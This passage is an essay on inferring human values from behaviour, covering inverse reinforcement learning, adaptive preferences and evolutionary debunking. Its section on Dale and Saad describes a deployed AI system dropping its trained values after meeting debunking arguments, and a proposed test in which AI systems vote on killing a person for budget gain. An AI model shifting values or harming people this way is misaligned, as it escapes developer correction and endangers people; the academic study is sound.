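Here R lists the reward of each situation, P_π holds the chances of moving from one situation to another when she acts as usual, P_a holds the same chances when she takes action a, and γ is the factor by which she discounts rewards one step later. The conditions mean that she can't gain by taking a once and then going back to her usual behaviour. They rule out some reward functions but leave a region of others, which always includes a reward of zero in every situation, because someone who cares about nothing can't gain by changing anything.

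Different reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, and some of the differences between them are harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the scale and zero point differ. Other differences matter because they can lead to different predictions of future behaviour.

Suppose 73% of the porters at a hospital sign up for an evening course. Under the Boltzmann choice rule with β at 1, the course is worth one point to them. They may enjoy it, or it may bore them but lead to a promotion next year worth 1.11 points, which they discount by a factor of 0.9. If everyone who takes the course gets promoted, a learner can't tell from the sign-up rate which explanation is right. At a second hospital, only half of those who take the course get promoted. Porters who enjoy it will still sign up at 73%, while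 the rate among porters who want promotion will fall to 62%.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that an observer can always trade present reward against future reward in this way. They assume that people choose with some randomness, much as in the Boltzmann rule. Take any behaviour π, and assign any number v(s) to each situation s. The reward

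f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will then produce exactly that behaviour. In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) is the chance that this leads to s′, and λ measures how random the choices are. The number v(s) is the total reward the person expects from s onwards, and her behaviour puts no limit on it. With 100 situations and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 undetermined.

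Needs and satisfiers raise the same difficulty. People may join a choir because they love singing or because they need company, and as long as the choir provides both, their attendance doesn't show which.

### Watching people under different conditions

Observing both hospitals would separate the two explanations of the evening course. Amin and Singh generalise this idea to a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes someone. If the learner can give actions any consequences, a few experiments will reveal everything about the reward except its units. A psychologist can come close to this by rebuilding a mouse's maze, but nobody can redesign a country to study the preferences of the people in it.

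Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in two environments is typically enough to recover the reward function up to an added constant, if people in both have the same reward function and the consequences of their actions differ sufficiently. Behaviour in each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for each situation, and setting the two formulas equal produces equations for these unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple test of whether the environments differ enough: with n situations, the equations must fix all but one of the 2n unknowns. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations, the equations fixed 35 of the 36 unknowns every time.

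Passing this test isn't enough when an observer has only a limited number of observations, as real observers do. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a person who moves between a good situation and a bad one. In one environment, she ends up in the bad situation 75% of the time whatever she does. In another, she ends up there 25% of the time, except that one action makes it very slightly more likely. This tiny difference is enough to pass the test, but someone who wanted the bad situation would behave almost identically, so an observer could easily learn the opposite of her real reward. A system that acted on that opposite reward in a third environment, where actions made a large difference, would keep returning to the bad situation. People whose society gives them few real options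 are in much the same position, since an observer can't learn much about what they want from their choices.

More recent work needs less data. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first observe someone in each available environment, then choose the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. But they assume that the reward function is the same in every environment, that it is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and that the learner knows how random people's choices are.

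More data from one environment cannot replace data from varied environments. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, whether people demonstrate a task, compare outcomes, correct a robot or stop it. Of these types of feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward most when feedback is unlimited, and demonstrations narrow it down most when feedback is scarce.

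Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner cannot identify the full reward, however many people it observes in different environments, if some conditions change regardless of what a person does, such as the weather or the stock market. Suppose a nurse finds life in a recession five points worse than life in a boom. The recession takes five points off every option open to her, so it doesn't change which one she picks, and her choices don't show how much she minds it.

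A learner may still predict behaviour well in these cases. In a simulated world with changing winds, Rolland and colleagues found that observing four people under different wind patterns was enough to work out how to behave under new ones, even though the observations did not identify the reward. A currency, a legal system or a caste can be like the wind for a person who has to act within it and cannot change it. A learner may be able to infer from her choices how she copes with it, but not how much better off she would be if someone changed it.

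Knowing in advance which terms make up a reward can help a learner when more observations don't. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm's investment decisions, where the equations fixed only 552 of the 799 values needed. Once they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the learner could recover the weights exactly. A trustworthy list of human needs might help in the same way, by specifying which terms to include.

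A person's stable needs are harder to infer from her behaviour when she anticipates how other people will respond to it. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), observers can't in general recover the complete rewards of players in a game, even with infinite data. In the ultimatum game, for example, a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear that the other player will reject a lower one.

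### Wants and mistakes

The methods described so far require the observer to know how a person turns her wants into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this requirement. They use the term planner, p, for whatever turns a person's reward R into her behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes her skill, biases and forgetfulness. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

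Any reward function will fit the observed behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. When the nurse takes soup, she may want soup and be good at getting what she wants, want the burger and reliably choose the wrong dish, or want nothing and take soup automatically. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if a system trying to help makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

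Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can run the correct account of a person's planner and reward to get her behaviour, then add a few lines specifying that she wants whatever she does. This explanation can't be much longer than the correct one. The same is true of an explanation that puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, which describes a person who wants the opposite of what she really wants and always fails to get it.

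They also argue that the correct account is probably more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is. In one experiment, for example, seeing an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, but if it is wrong, the correct account is still only as simple as the absurd ones, so a learner can't identify it by choosing the simplest account. The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the correct account was very short, but they would already have to know what that account was.

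Observing more environments doesn't solve this problem. Someone who reliably chooses what she likes least will do so in every society, and will look exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such an assumption, a system can learn from several imperfect people even if none of them is close to optimal, provided someone first specifies how far each falls short.

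The absurd explanations are easy to dismiss in practice, since nobody believes that people who eat when hungry are trying to starve. Social influence is harder to classify. Suppose a nurse takes extra shifts whenever her colleagues do. If she values belonging, this is part of her reward function R, and a helpful system would let her keep up with them. If she copies people without thinking, it is part of her planner p, and the system might do better to ask whether she really wants the shift.

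People often agree about whether a behaviour reflects a preference or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions, but they also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. People's sense of what counts as a mistake may therefore come partly from their society, which would make it hard to use that sense to remove society's influence.

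### Fixed tastes under changing constraints

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. This assumption would make people's choices much easier to interpret, because differences in behaviour would then come from differences in prices, incomes and what people have learned to do.

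In Stigler and Becker's best-known example, someone who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it, so she enjoys each further hour more and listens more. They say that her taste for musical enjoyment has stayed the same, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for music. They treat goods in general as ingredients from which people make the things they ultimately want, which is close to the distinction between satisfiers and needs.

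If Stigler and Becker are right, a learner can treat each society as another environment for the same underlying person. This would satisfy the results about several environments, which require one reward function and varying constraints. Economists and IRL researchers both want to find that reward function so they can predict behaviour when conditions change. Rolland and colleagues note that knowing how investors trade now isn't enough to predict what they will do under a new tax on trading, because that depends on what they want from trading.

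Stigler and Becker defended their assumption of fixed tastes mainly as a research strategy. If economists can blame every failed prediction on a change in tastes, they never have to look for a better explanation. This is a fair point, but their own approach can be just as flexible. It counts things like social distinction among the goods that people produce, so an economist can keep the assumption after any failed prediction by adding another such good.

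### Long hours in three societies

A small example shows how both explanations can fit the same facts. People in three societies choose between long and short working hours. In society A, long hours raise food security by 2 points and reduce leisure by 1, written (2, −1), and 73% of people choose them. In society B, the change is (1, −1), and 50% choose long hours. Everyone in the example has the same weight for food security, w_F, and the same weight for leisure, w_L, cares about nothing else, and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

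Under that rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing long hours equals the difference they make to a person's reward. The log-odds are about 1 in A and exactly 0 in B, so

2w_F − w_L = 1
w_F − w_L = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w_F = 1, so w_L = 1. People seem to care equally about food security and leisure.

In society C, long hours bring a change of (1, −2). The reward for choosing them should be 1 − 2 = −1, so the learner predicts that 27% of people will choose them, but 50% do. If the survey covered a few hundred people, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

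Perhaps people in C admire those who work long hours, and this status is worth 1 point. The total is then 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which gives 50%. Perhaps they care twice as much about food security as people elsewhere, so w_F is 2 in C and the total is 2 − 2 = 0. A leisure weight of 0.5 would also make the total 0. Or people in C may be choosing at random (β = 0) because they don't understand the terms of the jobs.

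Stigler and Becker would favour the status explanation, since it allows tastes to be the same everywhere. Bowles, who thinks institutions can change what people want, might suspect that C's economy has changed the weights. The status explanation is itself ambiguous, because everyone may want respect, with long hours earning it only in C, or people in C may have acquired a concern for status that people in A and B lack.

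Whether a law that shortened everyone's hours would help people in C depends on which explanation is true. If the explanation is status, the law could make them better off, since they would gain more in leisure than they lost in food security and nobody would lose status. If they care twice as much about food security, they would lose as much as they gained under the law.

### Why free weights can't be identified

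The explanations agree about C as it is now, but they disagree about what people from C would do under other terms.

| Explanation of the 50% in C | Long hours bring more food: (2, −2) | Long hours cost less leisure: (1, −1) | A person from C moves to A: (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status worth 1 point in C | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Food weight of 2 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| Leisure weight of 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 82% |
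| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the person leaves C's status system behind but keeps any unusual weights or habits.)

So a learner could make progress by observing C under several different terms. If every society may have its own weights, observing more societies once each doesn't help, because each adds one equation and two unknown weights.

The learner can no longer determine the original weights either. In A, weights of 2 for food and 3 for leisure fit just as well as weights of 1 and 1, because 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. In B, any two equal weights fit, so people there may care intensely about both or hardly at all about either. The earlier answer of 1 and 1 depended on assuming that A and B shared their weights, which the data couldn't confirm.

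Holding the weights for food and leisure constant across societies doesn't remove the problem if status can vary. If long hours also earn 1 point of status in A and B, the equations give a weight of 1 for food and 2 for leisure, and status in C has to be worth 3 points to explain the 50%. The estimated need for rest has doubled, although behaviour hasn't changed. With a separate status reward for each society, there are two more unknowns than equations, however many societies are observed.

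Watching C under several terms requires the weights and the value of status to stay the same while the terms change, and they may not. Employers who start paying more for long hours may also make those hours more prestigious. People's preferences can change over a long study, and using a system every day may change them.

Researchers sometimes compromise by assuming that weights can differ between societies, but probably not by much. Suppose the learner starts from weights of 1 and 1 and must explain the missing point in C. If it assumes a variance of 0.1 for each weight and 0.5 for status, its best estimate attributes 0.5 of the point to status and 0.5 to different weights. If it assumes a variance of 0.18 for each weight and 0.1 for status, it attributes only 0.1 to status. The split depends on the learner's starting assumptions, because the behaviour reveals only that one point is missing.

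Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar model. They start from a known list of values, represent each as a separate part of the reward, and let people weight the values differently. One of their two simulated tests involves choosing a route through a road network based on Shanghai's. The values in that test were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. The same would happen with working hours. If long hours always brought 1 point of food security for each point of leisure lost, the learner could find only the difference between the two weights, however many people it observed.

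### Evidence from outside ordinary choices

Physiological data could reveal some needs without relying on choices. A doctor can find an iodine deficiency in people who have never heard of iodine. Medical tests might show that people in society C are badly nourished. Extra food may be worth more to anyone who is short of it, so a weight of 2 in C could come from the same need that gives a weight of 1 in A. The learner could then fit one rule to all three societies, as it could for villages with different amounts of food.

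Physiological tests are better at detecting a lack than at showing what a person wants done about it. Someone on a religious fast may have low blood sugar and still refuse a meal. There is also no blood test for autonomy. Social conditions affect the body too. A worker's stress hormones may rise because long hours exhaust her or because she is ashamed to go home before her colleagues, so hormone levels wouldn't separate the need for leisure from the wish for status.

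A learner could also look at what people do when they are deprived of something. In 1944 and 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys kept 36 volunteers in Minnesota on a semi-starvation diet for about six months. The men thought about food constantly, some collected recipes, and many lost interest in sex and company. If people in very different societies give up the same pleasures to get the same thing they lack, a shared drive is a good explanation.

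Few experiments like this would be ethical today, and natural disasters usually take away food, safety and company together, so their effects are hard to separate. People deprived for years may also stop trying to get what they lack, and a learner could mistake this adaptive preference for contentment. Some deficiencies, such as a lack of iodine, produce no drive to correct them. A starving man's choices show how strong hunger can become, but they are a poor guide to how he would weigh food against friendship in an ordinary week.

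Migrants come closest to providing the data that the identification results require, because the same person makes choices under two sets of conditions. Someone from C who moves to A should choose long hours 73% of the time if status was the reason, but 95% if she has learned to care twice as much about food security. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow applied a similar idea to American shoppers in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012). When a household moved to another state, about 60% of the difference in brand purchases between the two states disappeared at once, presumably because of prices and what the shops stocked. The rest faded over decades.

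However, a taste can survive a move without being innate. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2016), David Atkin found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did, even in households that were short of calories, apparently because they kept buying the foods of their home state. A learner that treated every preference that persisted after a move as a biological need would wrongly count a taste for rice or wheat as one. Migrants also differ from the people who stay behind, and social influences from home often still affect them. If a woman from C still worries about what her relatives at home think of her hours, the status explanation predicts 88% in A, not 73%.

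Asking people for their reasons can reveal connections that aren't visible in their choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that standard IRL learns how much a person values an outcome but not why. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, but a learner may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. He proposes writing the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose having flu is 10 points worse for Miriam than not having it, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points to her, but it would be worth nothing if she were already immune. A learner that stored only the 1.2 would keep offering vaccines to people who couldn't benefit from them.

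With this structure, a learner can also predict what people want in new situations. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the stranger presumably values his health. Similarly, people in C could say whether they work long hours to feed their families or to impress their colleagues.

But people don't always know their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most favoured pairs further to the right, but said they had chosen on quality. People in C might be embarrassed to mention status and talk about their children's meals instead. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that a stated reason may also rest on a false belief, as when someone smokes because he thinks it harmless.

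That leaves assumptions about drives, such as Sarma and Hay's proposal that mammalian values lie beneath human ones. If a learner assumed that hunger and fatigue have the same weights everywhere, and that only food and leisure matter in A and B, it could attribute the whole missing point in C to social influence. But the answer for C depends on how much people dislike hunger compared with exhaustion, and biology offers much better evidence that they dislike both than about how the two compare. Drives can also mislead, as the craving for sugar does. If the learner assumed only that people dislike hunger and exhaustion, it could rule out the absurd possibility that people in C want to be hungry and tired, but all four explanations in the table would remain.

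## Whether the origin of a preference affects its moral authority

Suppose a learner somehow established that people in society C work long hours because they want respect. That would still leave open whether the learner should help them get respect. One critic might object that C's institutions taught people to seek respect through overwork, so helping them would only serve the institutions. Another might object that the pursuit of status is left over from life in small bands and gives nobody a reason to act. If a social origin and a biological origin can each discredit a preference, a learner may have no preferences left to serve.

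### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fox to question the kind of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it would be circular to justify his exclusion by his lack of interest.

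Elster objects to only some adjustments to circumstances. A pianist who injures her hand may decide to take up teaching, look for what is good in it, and come to love it. Elster calls this character planning. In adaptation, by contrast, a person's preferences change without her noticing. She usually comes to think less of what she can't have, and the change often goes further than her situation requires.

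It is harder to say why the difference matters. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) points out that an unconscious origin can't be the whole problem, since hunger and tiredness also arise without a decision. Agreement with what a person wants to want doesn't make a preference trustworthy either. He takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to believe she should obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. If she suppresses her reluctance, her desires will match her ideals, but she hardly seems freer.

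Colburn's own answer is that a person can hold an adaptive preference only while unaware of what explains it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour, but the pianist can think "I teach because I can no longer perform" and love teaching as much as before. This account doesn't condemn everything people learn from their society, since the nurse knows that her family taught her to refuse ham. It is less useful in practice, because people who lose one justification for a preference often find another. If the fox learned why he thought the grapes sour, he might start avoiding them for fear of wasps instead.

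### Contentment among deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen applied the same worry to poverty. People who have been poor for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what seems impossible, so a measure of satisfaction can make their deprivation look mild. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows had little property and often ate badly, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier.

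The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished, and they seemed to feel no anger. After a government programme told them about other ways of living, they began to demand water and electricity. They had become more discontented, but it would be perverse to conclude that the programme had harmed them.

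Nussbaum and Sen want governments to judge a life by what a person is able to do and be, which they call her capabilities, instead of by how satisfied she is. This raises the charge of paternalism, which also applies to AI systems. In her contribution to *Symposium on Amartya Sen's Philosophy* (2001), Nussbaum answers that the goal is to give people capabilities and let them choose whether to use them, so someone with plenty of food may still fast. But she admits that her idea of choice is itself normative and stresses a kind of critical reasoning that many people don't use.

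The philosopher Serene Khader thinks writers in this tradition too often treat poor women as if their minds were defective. She begins her essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* with a researcher's claim that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa struggle to finish school because they can't make decisions about their lives. But a girl whose parents can't pay the fees may have already decided that she wants to stay in school.

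According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* identifies several ways in which outsiders misread other people's preferences. They may take a choice among bad options for a settled preference. They may overlook a forced trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her his income and her physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

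Kandiyoti argues in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* that women work out strategies within definite constraints. In some of the households she describes, a young bride serves her husband's mother partly because she can expect her own sons' wives to serve her one day.

Behaviour alone can make a bargain look like a strong preference. Suppose a bride rates eating after the men at 3 points, eating with them and being beaten for it at −5, and eating with them in peace at 6. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, she eats last more than 99.9% of the time. A learner that recorded only what she did at meals would infer that she strongly prefers to eat last. If the beatings stopped and she knew it, she would eat last about 5% of the time. A woman who had come to believe that she deserved less would keep eating last even then.

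Khader's reply shows that adaptive preferences are less common than the apparent contentment of deprived people might suggest. Some of the widows near Calcutta, for example, may have seen no point in complaining to a stranger. The reply fits the women in Andhra Pradesh less well, because information changed what they wanted before their circumstances had improved much.

Khader still thinks that some adaptive preferences exist. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably give up if they examined them and had better conditions. She avoids saying that the conditions caused the preferences, so a bad origin isn't enough to discredit one. Her definition depends mostly on the idea of flourishing, which she deliberately keeps vague and expects outsiders to fill in by talking with the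 people concerned. The reviewer asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when it is a rational response to bad options, since only the options would need changing.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the corresponding argument about biology. She argues against realism about value, the view that at least some things are good or bad, or give people reasons to act, independently of everyone's attitudes. A realist thinks that Hitler was depraved and would have been even if everyone had admired him after careful reflection.

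1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must either deny that this influence is related to the independent truths about value, or say what the relation is.
3. If there is no relation, most of people's value judgements are probably false, because only an extraordinary coincidence would have made them match the truths.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value.
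5. As a scientific explanation, this is worse than one that doesn't mention such truths.
6. Realists therefore can't give an acceptable account of how their truths relate to what people value.

Street concludes that people should give up realism. They can keep their values if they stop thinking of them as perceptions of something independent.

To support the first premise, she points out that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to help their children before strangers, and to return favours. Animals that felt the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks genes encoded simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later learned to make. She doesn't claim that genes encode the judgements themselves. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often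 kill cubs that aren't their own, human morality would probably be very different. She also accepts that culture and reasoning have greatly affected what people value.

A realist who accepts the third premise can make the obvious reply that reasoning can correct for the influence of natural selection on people's values. Street answers that people can test a value only against their other values, together with the facts. If natural selection distorted all of their values, the ones they use for checking are as unreliable as the ones they check.

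In the fifth premise, Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should protect their children. The first is that it is true that they should, and knowing this helped our ancestors. The second is that the judgement simply caused parents to protect their children, and more of those children survived. Street prefers the second because it is clearer, needs no independent truths, and explains why people make these particular judgements.

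Each premise has critics. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that Street gives her evolutionary explanations too much weight. Many biologists have traced the ban on incest to people's apparent lack of attraction to those they grew up with. But the ban covers siblings rather than childhood companions, and it applies to everyone, whereas the lack of attraction affects only a person's own behaviour. Cofnas thinks groups powerful enough to enforce rules made moral norms to suit their interests, and that biology influenced those norms mainly by shaping what those groups wanted.

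If Cofnas is right, the origin of morality is more social than Street suggests, but this doesn't help moral realists much. A coalition that enforces its own interests is no more likely than natural selection to arrive at independent moral truths. He argues that early humans probably didn't discover such truths by reasoning and then enforce them.

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the option that Street rules out in her fifth premise and argues that the main objections to it fail. Other realists reject the fourth premise. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism doesn't require natural selection to have tracked the truth, but it faces a different version of the dilemma.

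### What debunking means for value alignment

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what arguments like Street's mean for AI. They conclude that, on a wide range of technical and philosophical approaches, "solving the alignment problem requires carefully addressing evolutionary debunking arguments", and they think this holds even if the arguments are unsound. They don't conclude that evolution has discredited human values.

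If a debunking argument makes people less sure of a value, it may change how much weight developers should have an AI system give that value. Many of these arguments challenge only one group of values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Giving a system people's actual preferences doesn't avoid the issue, because people may want it to take account of good evidence about where their values came from.

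Dale and Saad also argue that a capable system could abandon good values by itself. Even if developers give it good values in training, it may give them up if it first meets a debunking argument after release and finds it convincing. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, since a capable system could find them online or work them out. Dale and Saad doubt that inverse reinforcement learning would solve this on its own, partly because experts disagree about the right response to debunking, which leaves no agreed behaviour to learn from.

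Dale and Saad recommend that systems err towards changing their values too little. A safe system could become dangerous by responding wrongly to a debunking argument, but responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. This reasoning is persuasive where a mistake could be permanent. If current values contain serious errors, the policy would tend to preserve them, which Dale and Saad accept as long as people can correct the errors later.

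Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. The proposal is untested, but they suggest testing it by fabricating evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, then asking three systems to vote on killing someone for a small increase in their budget. If each had a 10% chance of voting yes, and their errors were independent, all three would vote yes 0.1% of the time. But if the three were versions of one model, as in Dale and Saad's illustration, they might share an error, and the chance could be much closer to 10%.

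### Whether these arguments commit the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is false. If someone learns from a liar that the Earth is round, the belief is still true. Elster and Street both argue from origins, which raises the question of whether they make this mistake.

Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery shows that you had no good reason for the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

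Suppose that without the pill you would have given the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A botany course that leads 90% of students to believe the claim if it is true, and 5% if it is false, would multiply those odds by 18 and raise the chance to 67%. The pill is equally likely to produce the belief whether or not the claim is true, so it leaves the chance at 10%. An origin can therefore remove the support for a belief without counting against it, and it isn't a fallacy to point this out.

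Elster's argument is similar. Suppose a hospital assigns nurses to day or night shifts at random, and after a year each group prefers the shift it has. The hospital can't cite these preferences as evidence that it assigned people well, because the nurses would have come to prefer whichever shift they were given. But this doesn't show whether the preferences are bad. The night nurses may now sleep well during the day and have friends who do the same, and moving them could make them miserable. So a preference may be a good reason not to change someone's situation now, even if it can't justify the arrangement that produced it.

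Street avoids the simple form of the fallacy too, because she argues that a process indifferent to the truth would match it only by luck. The difficulty for her argument is that nobody has a source of information about value that doesn't depend on human values, whereas someone who has taken the baobab pill can check an atlas. Street concludes that realists can't resolve the doubt she raises. A realist can answer that a doubt nobody could resolve is like the doubt that the whole world is an illusion, which most people feel entitled to ignore. Some philosophers also object that debunking arguments of this kind would discredit too many other beliefs. Arguments against particular values are easier to defend, because people can check those values against others that the argument doesn't challenge.

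The craving for sugar is the easiest case of this kind. Now that sugar is cheap, people crave it even when they already eat too much, so the craving is poor evidence that more would do them good. Doctors can establish this by examining blood and teeth, without settling anything about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The craving is a poor guide to health because the environment has changed. Its evolutionary origin alone doesn't discredit it, since thirst also evolved and is usually a good guide to when people should drink. Even when the craving misleads, the pleasure of eating something sweet still counts for something.

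### Whether needs escape both challenges

Needs look safer than preferences, and the philosopher David Wiggins explains why in *Claims of Need* (1985). Roughly, a person needs something if she will be harmed without it under any realistic and morally acceptable change in her circumstances. Unlike her wants, which depend on how she thinks about things, her needs depend mostly on how things are.

This answers the challenge about social origins fairly well. A woman who lacks iodine needs it however content she is with her diet. Wiggins's definition also distinguishes needing sugar from craving it. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low needs sugar at once, whether or not she craves it, while most people who crave a third biscuit won't be harmed by going without it.

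But calling something a harm already involves a value judgement. A doctor can measure a swollen thyroid without any view about what is good, but she needs such a view to say that the patient is worse off. Wiggins accepted that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm and that the answer depends partly on culture. His definition requires another value judgement because it limits the alternatives to morally acceptable ones. Doyal and Gough's test, whether a person can take part in social life, is easier to apply, but someone still has to judge that taking part matters.

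Street's argument therefore applies to needs too. The belief that injury and death are bad is the kind she thinks natural selection would have produced whether or not it was true. But people agree more about needs than about tastes. People who disagree about religion and politics mostly agree that blindness is bad for a person, so a claim based on blindness depends on fewer disputed assumptions than a claim based on somebody's tastes.

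Willing acceptance of low status is much harder to judge in this way. Studies of British civil servants that began in the 1960s found that men in the lowest grade died of heart disease at around three times the rate of men in the highest, and smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference. If low status causes some of those deaths, it does harm that a man content in the lowest grade might never notice. But a monk who takes the lowest place in his monastery and lives to ninety has apparently suffered no physical harm. People who agree on all the medical facts could still disagree about whether his position harms him in some other way, because they may disagree about whether equal standing with others is good in itself.

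### Three views of what gives a preference authority

Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that a person's reasons depend on what she wants. Reason can correct a desire that rests on a false belief, or show that she has chosen a bad means to her end, but it can't show that she ought to want something else. On this view, the origin of a desire matters only if it has left the person mistaken about something. The fox is wrong about the grapes, so his lack of interest in them has little authority. The craving for sugar counts as one desire among others, and is outweighed if the person cares more about her health. If a servant accepts her position because she believes that her caste is naturally inferior, learning the truth may change her mind. If she has no false beliefs and is still content, a strict Humean has no further grounds for objecting on her behalf.

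Peter Railton proposes a stronger correction, identifying a person's good with, roughly, what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street points out that on this theory, a long life would stop being part of a woman's good if she changed so much that, even fully informed, she would no longer want herself to want it. Street therefore doesn't count the theory as realist, so her dilemma for realists doesn't apply to it.

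Realists, unlike Humeans, can say that the servant's position wrongs her however she feels about it. For them, origins matter only as evidence of whether a belief about value is likely to be true. But they have to explain how they know such truths. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed people towards valuing survival and what promotes it, so their judgements would roughly match the truth even though selection never responded to that truth. This would explain the match without coincidence, provided that survival is good, but Street would object that Enoch relies on the kind of judgement that is in question. Realism therefore supports the firmest objection to contented deprivation, but has the most trouble explaining how anyone could know that the objection is correct.

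Street herself favours constructivism. In her version, people's reasons for action depend on which of their value judgements they would keep after making them consistent with one another and with the facts. The servant's acceptance of her position has authority if it would survive this process, including learning how it arose. It probably wouldn't if she also believes that her daughter deserves better. On reflection, many people would disown the craving for sugar but keep their love for their children, although evolution helped shape both.

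Dale and Saad warn that people's values can be debunked even on a constructivist view. In their example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief if they learned certain facts about how it evolved. For a constructivist, evidence for those facts is evidence that the belief is mistaken.

For a Humean, the dispute between biological and social accounts of preference matters mainly for prediction, because a desire gives a person a reason to act while they have it, whether it will fade next year or last a lifetime. Realists can't infer that a motive is good just because it is innate or permanent. If hostility to strangers turned out to be as old and widespread as parental love, that would give them no reason to encourage it.

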